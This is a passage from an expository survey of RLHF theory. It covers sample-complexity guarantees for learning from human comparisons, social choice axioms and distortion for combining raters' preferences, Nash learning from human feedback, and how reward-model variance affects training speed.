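Despite this, Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge on the true reward if people follow the Plackett–Luce model. With enough data, the full likelihood is more accurate, so a developer could get the same accuracy from fewer rankings. Their simulations with three random features show the same advantage, which is larger with nine answers per ranking than with four. Their bound for limited data is worse for the full likelihood, which they attribute to a loose proof. The large-sample advantage follows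 from a general property of maximum likelihood, for which they cite a 1960 paper, and would be equally useful for estimating the strength of racehorses from their finishing order.

Comparisons carry less information than numerical rewards, since anyone who knows the rewards can work out the comparisons. Wang, Liu and Jin, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, published at NeurIPS in 2023, asked how much this costs. They put an interface between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and the human raters:

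1. The algorithm tries some behaviour and requests its reward.
2. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. If they all nearly agree on how much better this behaviour is than a fixed baseline, it returns that number and nobody has to answer a question.
3. Otherwise, it has people compare the behaviour with the baseline many times and converts the win rate into a score.
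4. It then discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

The algorithm doesn't need to try more behaviours than it would if it were given the true rewards. The number of questions people must answer depends on how complicated the reward is and how accurate the result must be, but not on how long the algorithm trains. For a linear reward, it grows roughly with the square of the number of features. The guarantee requires that the initial set of rewards contains the true one and that the curve relating score differences to win rates is known. It also requires that repeated comparisons of the same pair give independent answers, which a developer would not get by asking one person the same question a hundred times.

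Wang and colleagues conclude that preference feedback is technically "not difficult to address given the existing knowledge of RL with reward feedback". By this account, comparisons alone do not make RLHF a new theoretical problem. They credit Ailon and colleagues with an earlier reduction from preference feedback to reward feedback, for bandits, in 2014. When preferences contain cycles, no reward fits them, so Wang and colleagues search for a von Neumann winner by solving a game between two reward-based learners.

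They do find some conceptual differences. The comparisons may not determine the best policy if nobody knows the curve, or if raters never make mistakes. Suppose everyone always prefers a good answer to a fair one, and a fair one to a poor one. The developer learns the order of the answers but not how far apart their rewards are. If one policy always gives fair answers and another gives good and poor answers equally often, she cannot tell which has the higher average reward. The method needs raters who are inconsistent, and more inconsistent when two answers are close in reward.

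The learner in this reduction can also choose what to try. Zhan and colleagues proved that a learner limited to a fixed batch of data can do much worse with comparisons of whole sequences than with a reward for each step. For example, suppose each conversation has two replies, each either brief or detailed, and its score is the sum of the replies' scores. The batch contains only conversations that go from brief to detailed or from detailed to brief, and raters are evenly split between the two. They would split this way if they liked brief replies at both turns, or if they liked detailed replies at both turns. A reward for each reply would show which policy is best, but no number of further comparisons of this kind can, even though each kind of reply appears in half of the conversations at each turn.

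The lower bounds show that, in general, covering each step separately is not enough. In the worst case, the amount of data has to grow with the coverage ratio for the whole sequence, which is how many times more often the target policy produces a sequence than the data do. If, at each of 20 independent steps, the target policy always makes a choice that appears in half the data, the ratio is 2 for each step but $2^{20}$, about a million, for the sequence.

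Zhan and colleagues consider every reward function that fits the data well and choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. If the data cover a target policy well enough, the chosen policy matches it up to an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. With a suitable baseline, the chosen policy is also at least as good as the one that generated the data, apart from small statistical errors. But they describe the optimization as "computationally hard in general" and suggest a more practical approximation.

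A chatbot's answer is a long sequence of words, and any batch contains at most a tiny fraction of the good answers. The bandit version treats a whole answer as a single action, which hides this problem. With or without that simplification, a developer has to rely on the reward having enough structure, such as linear features, for comparisons of some answers to be informative about others.

### The KL penalty and the choice of comparisons

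Unlike these results, *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, by Xiong and colleagues, builds the KL penalty into the goal. They point out that a policy that simply maximizes a reward for safety might refuse to answer anything, so they judge a policy by the penalized training objective, whose optimum is a stochastic policy.

For a fixed batch of data, Xiong and colleagues prove a guarantee similar to the one for ordinary linear bandits. A pessimistic method falls short of any other policy in the class by at most the estimation error times a measure of how poorly the data cover that policy. They call the proof "rather standard in offline learning", apart from the steps that deal with the penalty and the random policy. They also assume an oracle that returns the exact optimum for any reward function. For a language model, this oracle replaces the entire reinforcement learning stage,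 which they describe elsewhere as unstable and hard to tune.

Xiong and colleagues then let the developer collect new comparisons in batches, as some companies do about once a week. In each comparison, one policy makes the best use of the data so far and a second policy supplies the other answer. Only the first policy has to be good, so the second can give poor answers if they are informative. This suits work with paid raters much better than the dueling-bandit regret that Yue and colleagues designed for search engines. If the original data are already fairly diverse, the reference policy can serve as the second policy. After a number of batches that grows roughly with the number of features, the first policy from at least one batch is close to optimal, with an error that shrinks as the batches get larger. This result requires the original data to be comparable in quantity to the new data.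 As evidence that this is realistic, they cite Llama 2, for which Meta started with 1.5 million public comparisons and added 1.4 million of its own.

All the bounds so far are weak when the rewards have a wide range, because each contains a factor that grows exponentially with that range, like the $1/\gamma$ in the bound for maximum likelihood. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain where this factor comes from in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, which studies how to collect new comparisons. Suppose a poor answer scores 0, a decent one 8 and an excellent one 10. Against the poor answer, the decent one loses about once in 3,000 comparisons and the excellent one about once in 22,000, so a developer needs thousands of comparisons to tell them apart. If she compares them directly, the excellent one wins 88% of the time, and a few dozen comparisons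 are enough.

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore keeps improving the opponent. It starts by comparing new answers with those of the reference policy, trains for a while, and then uses the resulting policy to supply the second answer in the next stage. Each stage improves on the last by a constant amount, so the number of stages only has to match the reward range $R$. To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, the algorithm needs a number of comparisons of order

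$$\frac{d\,R^7}{\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring logarithms. This was the first such bound to be polynomial in $R$, and it answered an open question from 2024, when theorists had conjectured that the exponential factor might be unavoidable.

A bound that grows like $R^7$ is still large. If errors in rewards are $e^R$ times as large as errors in win rates, the number of comparisons grows like $e^{2R}$. Leaving constants aside, $R^7$ falls below $e^{2R}$ once $R$ passes about 6.6, where the best answer beats the worst about 99.9% of the time. At $R = 5$, $R^7$ is more than three times larger, and at $R = 10$ it is about 50 times smaller. Chen and colleagues have in mind questions with a single correct answer, where such lopsided comparisons are common. For matters of taste, the older bounds may be no worse.

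The theorem also assumes that win rates are linear in known features, although an appendix relaxes this assumption, and it requires the KL penalty to become negligible as training goes on. The experiments, on an eight-billion-parameter language model, omit a term from the objective because it was too slow to compute. The paper proves that the simplified version still has a similar guarantee, so the gap between theorem and experiment is narrower than in many papers.

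Choosing comparisons well is hard. A learner that can gather more data has reason to be optimistic instead of pessimistic, which means trying options it has little data on because they might be good. In the example with A, B and C, an optimistic learner would try C again, and a few more comparisons would show whether its two wins were luck. Optimism works well in ordinary bandits, and several recent methods add an optimistic bonus to DPO-style training.

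Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved that some of these methods can get stuck. In their example, three answers are equally likely under the reference policy, and the first has reward 1 while the others have reward 0. One existing method draws both answers in each comparison from its current policy. With probability 4/9, the first answer does not appear in the opening comparison. The method then has no data comparing the first answer with the other two, so the bonus leads it to estimate that at least one of them beats the first by the largest possible margin. The probability that it produces the first answer falls to at most about $e^{-r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward that the model allows. It keeps comparing the two bad answers with each other, which provides no information about the good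 one.

With probability at least 16%, the method loses at least half a point in every later round until round $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$, so its regret grows linearly until then. If $r_{\max}/\beta$ is 10, this is about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan note that the best values of $\beta$ for InstructGPT were around 0.01 to 0.02. With $\beta = 0.02$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the method could be stuck for more than $10^{21}$ rounds.

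An obvious repair is to draw the second answer from the reference policy. This can fail for the reason that Chen and colleagues give. If the reference policy nearly always gives a terrible answer, both of the better ones beat it every time, and the learner cannot tell which is best. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. The regret of their method grows like

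$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)},$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, and all the other factors are polynomial once $\beta$ is fixed. With $\beta = 1$ this is $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000 for a million rounds. With $\beta = 0.02$ it is about 1,070, hardly more than the 1,000 that a rate of $\sqrt{T}$ would give.

The negative result is more useful to developers, because a method that can fail with three answers and no prompts has no general guarantee for a chatbot. It doesn't show that the method usually fails in practice, since real models can use similarities between answers, and these three answers have none. The positive result is harder to apply to real models for the same reason. It covers a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, and its bound grows with the square of the list's length. If the list contains every possible text of a few hundred words, the bound is too large to be useful. Li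 and Yan leave prompts to future work.

### Learning errors and deliberate randomness

Many developers use no exploration bonus. They sample answers from the current model, collect comparisons, refit and repeat. As described in the previous section, the KL penalty keeps this greedy method trying different answers. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* showed that the method's regret, measured as the shortfall in the penalized objective, is of order $\log T$. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, argues that even this result understates how well greedy training works, because this measure of regret conflates whether the learner knows which answer is best with how it randomizes among answers.

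When two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one scores a point higher, the optimal penalized policy gives the better response with probability $\sigma(1/\beta)$, which is 0.73 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.99995 at $\beta = 0.1$. So at $\beta = 1$, a learner that knows the rewards perfectly and follows this policy still gives the worse response 27% of the time. Kang proposes judging only the response that the learner ranks first, and calls this measure temperature-zero regret, after the setting at which a language model always produces its most likely output. By this measure, a learner that ranks the two responses correctly has no regret at either value of $\beta$.

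Kang attributes the remaining $\log T$ in the older measure to the randomness itself. This is slightly loose, because the benchmark policy randomizes too, and a learner with perfect knowledge would match it exactly. The learner incurs regret by randomizing in slightly wrong proportions. If it estimates the gap in the example as 1.2 points, it gives the better response 77% of the time instead of 73%. The resulting regret is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two policies, about 0.004 per round at $\beta = 1$. As the estimate improves, this regret typically falls like $1/t$ in round $t$, which sums to about $\log T$ over $T$ rounds. The learner ranked the responses correctly throughout, so its temperature-zero regret is zero.

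Kang proves that the total temperature-zero regret of greedy training, including an online version of DPO, stays below a constant however long training continues. The proof assumes that the true reward function belongs to a suitably bounded set of functions and that every prompt has a best answer that beats all others by at least a fixed margin. Because of this margin, once the reward estimates are accurate enough, the answer they rank highest is the best one and remains so. Similar results were already known for greedy bandit algorithms when the data are varied enough on their own, whereas here the KL penalty provides the variety.

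A fixed margin is a strange assumption for text, where changing a comma can produce a different answer that is just as good. Kang defends it by arguing that developers can often treat imperceptible differences as ties, and that comparisons of nearly equal answers are unreliable anyway. The constant in the bound is a bigger problem because it contains a factor of $e^{4BK/\beta}$, where $B$ is the largest reward in absolute value after centring and $K$ is the number of answers that people compare at a time. In the example with two responses, $B$ is at least 0.5, so the factor is at least about 55 at $\beta = 1$ and more than $10^{17}$ at $\beta = 0.1$. Real regret may be far lower than this upper bound, but at realistic values of $\beta$ the theorem can't explain why greedy training works so quickly. It does show that the older measure of regret can keep growing after the learner has found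 the best answer.

The measure a developer should care about depends on how she uses the model. Chatbots usually sample their answers, so users see the randomness. Someone who wants the single best solution to a programming problem may prefer the temperature-zero measure, although finding the highest-scoring text of all possible texts is itself hard.

### Assumptions behind the guarantees

| Source | Reward | Raters | Optimization |
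|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Linear in known features | Bradley–Terry or Plackett–Luce | Exact for linear rewards, approximate for neural networks |
| Wang and colleagues | Any class that contains the true reward and is not too complex | Known curve, independent repeat answers | An existing reward-based algorithm |
| Zhan and colleagues | Any class that contains the true reward | Known curve | Hard in general |
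| Xiong and colleagues | Linear in known features | Bradley–Terry | An oracle finds the optimum |
| Chen and colleagues | Class contains the true reward; win rates linear in known features | Bradley–Terry | Exact optimum in every round |
| Li and Yan | Any scores for a fixed list of answers | Bradley–Terry | Exact optimum in every round |
| Kang | Class contains the true reward; clear best answer to every prompt | Generalized Bradley–Terry | Exact best fit in every round |

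Except for the part of Wang and colleagues' paper on cyclic preferences, every guarantee here assumes that a single set of hidden scores explains all the comparisons, up to random noise, as if one consistent rater had made them. That assumption is why 600 wins out of 1,000 could be converted into a lead of 0.41 points. If 60% of the raters always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, the win rate is the same, but the 0.41-point lead doesn't describe any rater's preferences.

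The guarantees also assume realizability, meaning that the true reward is among those the learner considers. This assumption is demanding with linear features, which must be right before training starts. Pessimism does not protect against a model that violates it. A lower confidence bound accounts for having too little data and tightens as data accumulate, so a misspecified model can end up excluding the true reward with high confidence.

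Whether optimization is tractable matters most for the methods of Zhan, Xiong, Chen and their colleagues, because developers would have to run approximations of them. Lower bounds on the amount of data hold either way, because when a batch of data fits two opposite rewards, as with the brief and detailed replies, faster computation doesn't help determine which is correct.

The results of Zhu, Wang and Zhan and their colleagues would be the same without any mention of language models. This is nearly true of Chen and colleagues' bound, since the KL penalty's effect on it fades and lopsided comparisons also occur in chess. The theorems of Xiong and colleagues, Li and Yan, and Kang hold for any reference policy, including one that controls a robot. But their central questions come from combining comparisons with a KL penalty, which theorists began to study because companies train language models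 that way.

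## What ranking and social choice theorems prove about combining preferences

The bandit guarantees assume one set of hidden scores, but real comparisons come from many people who disagree. Social choice theory studies rules for combining the votes of people who disagree, and its theorists took up RLHF quickly. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) list nine other papers connecting social choice and RLHF that appeared during the eight months they worked on theirs.

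### Fitting one reward is a voting rule

Suppose five raters each compare every pair of three answers to a prompt once. Three raters rank the answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B and A to C, by 3 to 2 each time. But B beats C by 5 to 0, so B has 7 wins, against 6 for A and 2 for C, and a Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first.

It does so because the likelihood is highest when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number:

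$$\sum_{j \neq i} n\,\sigma(r_i - r_j) = W_i,$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons per pair and $W_i$ is the number of wins for answer $i$. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the order of the scores has to match the order of the win totals. In the example, the fit puts B about 0.3 points ahead of A. It predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although A won 60% of those comparisons.

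Ranking by total wins is the same as the Borda count, an old voting rule in which each voter gives an answer one point for every answer she ranks below it. A developer who fits a single reward has therefore chosen a voting rule, perhaps without meaning to. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that the match is exact only with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward. With sparse data and a reward model that shares parameters across prompts, the developer is still combining votes, but the rule is harder to identify.

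Borda is a defensible choice here, since nobody ranks B last and two raters rank A last, but some of its known weaknesses matter for chatbots. If the developer drops C from the data, A wins by 3 to 2. If she keeps C and adds three near-copies of B, and raters choose among the versions of B at random, A has 15 wins and each version of B has 14.5. Language models easily produce near-copies, so the winner can depend on how she sampled the answers. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang showed in 2025 that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can protect against copies, as *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) summarizes. This result is useful to a developer, unlike the equivalence with Borda alone, for which the same paper cites work from 2009.

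She could also choose a different rule, though she would still have to decide which one. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs loss functions whose optima match other classical voting rules.

### Axioms for linear rewards

Social choice theorists often compare voting rules by axioms, which are requirements that a good rule should meet. Ge and colleagues use two main ones. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter prefers one answer to another, the combined ranking places the preferred answer higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, the rule returns that ranking.

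In their model, which they call linear social choice, each answer has known features and each voter scores answers by her own weights on those features. The rule must return a ranking that some single set of weights can produce. Zhu and colleagues made the same linear assumption, but with one set of weights shared by all raters.

Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting violates both axioms in this setting, as does fitting with any other loss from a broad convex family. A simplified version of the construction in their proof shows how. Suppose 60% of raters like warm answers and, to a lesser extent, detailed ones, with weights of 3 and 1. The other 40% only want less detail. Every rater compares every pair of these four answers:

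| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.50 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.32 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | −0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

Everyone prefers Z to Y, the majority because Z is slightly warmer and the minority because it is slightly briefer, but the fit still ranks Y higher. The warm answers in the data are also the detailed ones, so the fit assigns some of the majority's preference for warmth to detail, which lowers Z's score because Z is briefer.

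The failure on majorities was already known, because Borda fails the same axiom in the five-rater example, even without features. The failure on unanimous preferences is new and results from restricting the reward to a linear form. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia had shown in 2020 that Bradley–Terry fitting respects unanimity when the reward can take any form.

Ge and colleagues conclude that current RLHF practice is "flawed from an axiomatic viewpoint". However, the axioms only concern order, and the error in the example is tiny. With a KL coefficient of 0.02, a score gap of 0.001 raises the trained model's odds of giving Y rather than Z by about 6%. The theorem doesn't show how large such errors get with real features.

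An obvious fix is to count only which answer the majority prefers in each pair. This restores majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule of this kind can always respect unanimity. Such a rule counts a 5 to 0 vote the same as a 3 to 2 vote, so when no set of weights can satisfy every majority, it may violate a unanimous one.

Their own proposal, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, uses each answer's Copeland score, the number of rivals it beats by a majority. The rule first excludes every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. It then fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the answer with the highest Copeland score among those that some set of weights can still put there. In the five-rater example, A has a Copeland score of 2 and comes first if the features allow it. The rule satisfies both axioms and two others, and it runs in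 polynomial time by solving a series of small linear programs.

Ge and colleagues say that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform existing methods. They concede that no developer could get complete rankings from every rater, but reply that the rule needs only the majority's choice and any unanimous preferences, which a developer could estimate from a sample. That works if many people compare the same pair, but with one comparison per pair, every preference looks unanimous. Different weights can also produce the same ranking of the listed answers but different rankings of new ones, which a reward model is meant to score. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) gets closer to practice with an algorithm that accepts partial preferences and cycles. The algorithm violates the two axioms less often than linear Bradley–Terry fitting, but making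 it efficient for large numbers of answers remains an open problem.

### Separate rewards for separate groups

A developer could fit one reward per group and combine the rewards afterwards, instead of pooling the comparisons. Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, motivate this with an example in which half the users value answer A at 1, B at 0 and C at 0.9, while the other half value A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.9. Choosing C gives an average value of 0.9. They argue that pooled comparisons can't separate the three answers, so the policy would pick at random and average 0.63.

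This is true only if raters always choose the answer they value more. Zhong and colleagues otherwise assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, half of the raters choose between A and C almost at random and the other half favour C 71% of the time, so C wins 59% of the pooled comparisons and comes first. If raters never make mistakes, fitting each group separately doesn't help much either, because the comparisons show only how each group ranks the answers.

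Zhong and colleagues consider three ways of combining different groups' rewards. The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum, the Nash rule maximizes the product of each group's gain over its worst outcome, and the leximin rule helps the worst-off group first. Suppose one answer gives two groups 0.9 and 0.2, another gives them 0.7 and 0.35, and a third gives them 0.45 each, and each group's worst outcome is 0. The utilitarian rule picks the first answer, the Nash rule the second and the leximin rule the third. An advantage of the Nash rule is that rescaling one group's rewards doesn't change its choice. A group whose members choose more consistently gets rewards with a wider spread, which gives it more influence under the utilitarian rule.

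For the Nash rule, a pessimistic method falls short of the best policy by at most about

$$M\,C^*\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{n} + \frac{d\,r^2\log d + r\log(M/\delta)}{Mn}},$$

where $M$ is the number of groups, $n$ the number of comparisons from each, $d$ the number of features, and $C^*$ a coverage factor. The groups' weights differ in only $r$ underlying dimensions, so each group's data help to estimate the others' rewards. With 1,000 features, 1,000 groups and $r = 5$, the numerator under the square root is about 200, where learning each group separately would give about 1,000. But the theorem requires $n$ to be much larger than $d$, so every group would have to supply well over 1,000 comparisons. That rules out treating each rater as a group of one. The data must also cover each group's worst policy as well as the best overall policy, because the Nash rule measures gains from the worst.

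The main change for a developer is that she would have to decide in advance what the groups are and record which group each comparison came from.

### How far average welfare can fall

Even an unlimited number of pooled comparisons can mislead. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how badly in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(s(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $s$ measures how decisive users are. (The paper writes $s$ as $\beta$, the letter used above for the KL price.) A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

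Some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(s) = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}.$$

If users pick a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, $s$ is about 4.6 and $D(s)$ is about 2.34. The loss arises because once a user's preference is strong, making it stronger barely changes how often they choose the preferred answer. For example, suppose 10% of users value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 90% value A at 0 and every other answer at about 0.048. A then wins half its comparisons with each other answer, because the first group chooses it almost every time and the second slightly favours the alternative. All the other pairs are even too, so the data don't distinguish A from the other answers, even though its average utility is 0.1 and theirs is 0.043.

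If each user makes several comparisons, a method might identify A from the fact that the same people keep choosing it. Gölz and colleagues extend the lower bound only to rules that rarely choose an answer that loses to every rival, so unusual methods might still do this. A developer who wants to use such a method needs to record who made each comparison.

RLHF without a KL limit has a distortion of at most $D(s)^2$, or about 5.5 at $s = 4.6$. The lower bound is about $s$, but only when $s$ is large, since at $s = 3$ it would exceed the upper bound of about 2.7. These are also new results about voting. If voters never make mistakes, Borda has infinite distortion, and even the best randomized rules do worse as the number of options grows. Random mistakes reduce distortion because their frequency gives some information about how strong voters' preferences are.

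With a KL limit, the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially in $s$. Suppose that $s = 4.6$, that 96% of users value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, and that the other 4% value only B, at 1. Nearly all the comparisons involve C. B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C 4.6% of the time, so the fit ranks B above A, although A would beat B in 70% of direct comparisons. If the reference policy rarely gives C and the KL limit keeps C rare, RLHF selects B over A, even though B's average utility is 0.04 and A's is 0.21.

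This requires comparisons from a very different distribution than the reference policy's. OpenAI collected most of the InstructGPT comparisons on answers from models similar to its reference policy. Gölz and colleagues do not know whether the exponential loss can occur when the data come from the reference policy itself. A developer who reuses public comparisons of other models' answers has more reason to worry. So do the operators of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots with a Bradley–Terry fit. It shows new and highly ranked models more often, and RLHF's distortion can be unbounded when the pairs are not independent draws.

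### Nash learning

The method in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) achieves $D(s)$ exactly, with or without a KL limit. It trains a preference model instead of a single reward. The preference model takes two answers and estimates the probability that a random person prefers one to the other. The method then searches for a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which two policies compete for people's preference.

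The proof of the distortion bound is short. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues bound the curve $\sigma$ by straight lines, which gives

$$0 \;\le\; P(\text{Nash beats best}) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{s}{4}\,\bar u_{\text{Nash}} - \big(\sigma(s)-\tfrac12\big)\,\bar u_{\text{best}},$$

where $\bar u$ is average utility. Rearranging gives a ratio of at most $D(s)$. With a KL limit, both policies have to respect it and the argument is the same.

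Without the KL term, the equilibrium is the von Neumann winner from the dueling-bandit literature, which voting theorists have called a maximal lottery since the 1980s. Munos and colleagues added the KL term and an algorithm, Nash-MD, that trains the current policy against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. After $T$ steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$, where $\tau$ is the weight on the KL term. At $\tau = 0.1$, reaching a divergence of 0.1 takes up to 8,000 steps. The proof assumes exact knowledge of the preferences and a separate adjustable probability for every answer. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves convergence for policies with a more realistic parametrization.

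Munos and colleagues argue that their method suits diverse preferences better than RLHF does. In their example, three types of people have preferences that together form a cycle. If the types make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the Nash policy gives the three answers 34%, 34% and 32% of the time, whereas RLHF gives only one of them. The contrast is much weaker with a KL penalty, because the three fitted scores are almost equal. Starting from an even split and with a KL penalty weight of 0.1, RLHF would give the top-scoring answer only 38% of the time. The Nash policy also doesn't always spread its choices. In the five-rater example it always gives A, because A beats both rivals, even though two of the five raters like A least.

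In a text summarization experiment, a large language model used as a judge chose summaries from the best Nash-MD variant over those from an RLHF baseline in about 60% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues say this does not show that Nash-MD is better, because the two methods relied on different learned models.

The distortion result is still the best theoretical reason to consider replacing the single reward, but it is a worst-case guarantee for one prompt with a fixed list of answers. Its error term depends on how often the rarest answer appears in the data. With 10,000 equally common answers, the guarantee needs well over 100 million comparisons to be useful. The theorem also doesn't account for a real preference model's ability to generalize from similar answers.

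### Rankings of more than two answers

A ranking of nine answers should be worth more than a single comparison. Yet the limited-data guarantee that Zhu and colleagues proved for Plackett–Luce rankings gets worse in proportion to the square of the length, which makes it about 20 times weaker for nine answers than for two. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, report that two later guarantees get worse with the cube. They prove a bound that improves instead. If every ranking has $K$ answers and a developer collects $T$ of them, her policy falls short of the best by at most about

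$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}},$$

ignoring logarithms and a polynomial dependence on the size of the weights. Their algorithm chooses sets of answers about which it is most uncertain on average.

She needs 4.5 times fewer rankings of nine answers than comparisons of two for the same accuracy. But raters have to read $KT$ answers in total, so by this bound she gains nothing per answer read. Lee and colleagues' lower bound, of order $d/(K\sqrt{T})$, does not rule out a better method.

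Ranking theorists had found a similar benefit before most of them wrote about RLHF. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, showed that learning the order of the top $m$ items in each set cuts the number of rounds by a factor of $m$. Learning only the winner brings essentially no improvement over pairs, however large the set. Their items had no features or prompts, and Lee and colleagues add both. The 2019 result is at least as useful to a developer, because it means that if raters are going to read nine answers, she should ask them to rank the top few instead of picking only the best.

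Lee and colleagues also found in their experiments that splitting rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did, worked better than using the full Plackett–Luce likelihood. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that the full likelihood does better with enough data, but it gives developers little reason to change. One argument for full rankings comes from work by Xu and Kankanhalli, described in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026). They found that the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models both become fragile when preferences are nearly certain, though Plackett–Luce less so. If A and C each beat B 99.9% of the time, a Bradley–Terry fit treats A and C as equal. If A's figure rises to 99.99%, the fit predicts that A beats C 91% of the time.

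### Whether raters form an electorate

In an election, everyone votes on the same short list. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Dai and Fleisig objected in 2024 that language models are different because they have too many possible outputs to list and the model changes while the developer collects data. Raters also see different prompts, and on a factual question a minority answer may be wrong. In that case it makes sense to treat disagreement as noise around a true score, as the Bradley–Terry approach does, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge this. Finding out whether raters' choices reflect stable preferences requires experiments.

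Defenders of the voting view can reply that the developer combines conflicting judgements anyway. When two raters disagree about an answer, the reward model still gives it one score, and somebody's preference counts for less. Linear social choice also partly addresses the first objection, since it uses features to extend a ranking to answers that nobody compared.

The reply succeeds for the equivalence with Borda and for the examples of failure, which need only a few answers and a few people who disagree. It is weaker for the positive guarantees, because a developer can't check that a rule respects unanimous preferences when each rater has seen a different handful of answers.

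Elections also have rules about who may vote, but the theorems take the voters as given. A better voting rule would have combined the preferences of InstructGPT's contractors more faithfully, but the people who later used the models would still have had no vote.

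## What optimization theorems prove about reward models and training losses

Many of the theorems so far assume that a developer can find the best policy for a given objective. In practice, she adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps, and training can be slow, stall or collapse. Optimization theorists study these steps. For RLHF, they have examined how the shape of the objective affects training, which loss function to use, how to treat the task as two nested optimization problems, and whether training on some prompts carries over to others.

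### Accurate reward models that train slowly

Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure accuracy, the share of answer pairs that the model ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training very slow.

Suppose a language model gives three answers with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the first answer is truly the best and the third the worst. Each probability comes from an adjustable number called a logit, and raising an answer's logit makes the answer more likely. Policy gradient methods, which developers use for the reinforcement learning stage, move the logits in the direction that increases the average score fastest. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the slope for answer $i$ is

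$$p_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $p_i$ is its probability, $r_i$ its score and $\bar r$ the average score. Two reward models give very different slopes:

| Reward model | Scores | Pairs in the right order | Variance of the scores | Slope for the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 | 3 of 3 | 0.00004 | 0.003 |
| Spread out | 1.0, 0.0, 0.2 | 2 of 3 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The spread-out model wrongly puts the third answer above the second, but it pushes the best answer up about 80 times as hard.

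The theorem is about reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among answers that the language model is likely to give. The time that training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

$$\Big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\Big)^{-1/3},$$

with a constant that depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty, the length of the answers and the network. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own scores. A gentle slope at the start would not be enough to prove it, because the slope might quickly steepen. Razin and colleagues show that low variance also keeps the higher derivatives small, so the slope can't change fast.

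They then compare reward models for a simplified policy that has a separate logit for every answer. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow, and another that misranks almost every pair of answers but makes training fast. The fast one gives a high score to a single good answer and correctly ranks only the pairs that include it, about 0.2% of all pairs if there are 1,000 answers. They also prove that the better of two reward models can depend on the language model being trained, because the variance of the reward depends on which answers that language model tends to give.

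The example with three answers exaggerates the problem in one respect, because the developer could multiply the flat model's scores by 50. This keeps their order and raises the slope for the best answer to 0.15. With a KL penalty, however, it has the same effect on the final policy as dividing $\beta$ by 50. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the best answer 45% of the time with the original scores and 59% with the multiplied scores. If she also multiplies $\beta$ by 50, the optimal policy is the same as for the original scores and, with exact slopes, training runs 50 times faster. Low variance is therefore only meaningful relative to the scale of the rewards and the KL penalty.

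Razin and colleagues deal with this by putting all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. They add that real training estimates slopes from samples, so larger rewards also amplify the noise in those estimates. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the trends. Even on a common scale, a reward model can have low variance if it uses most of its range on answers the language model rarely gives. For example, it might separate gibberish from fluent text very well but score all fluent answers about the same.

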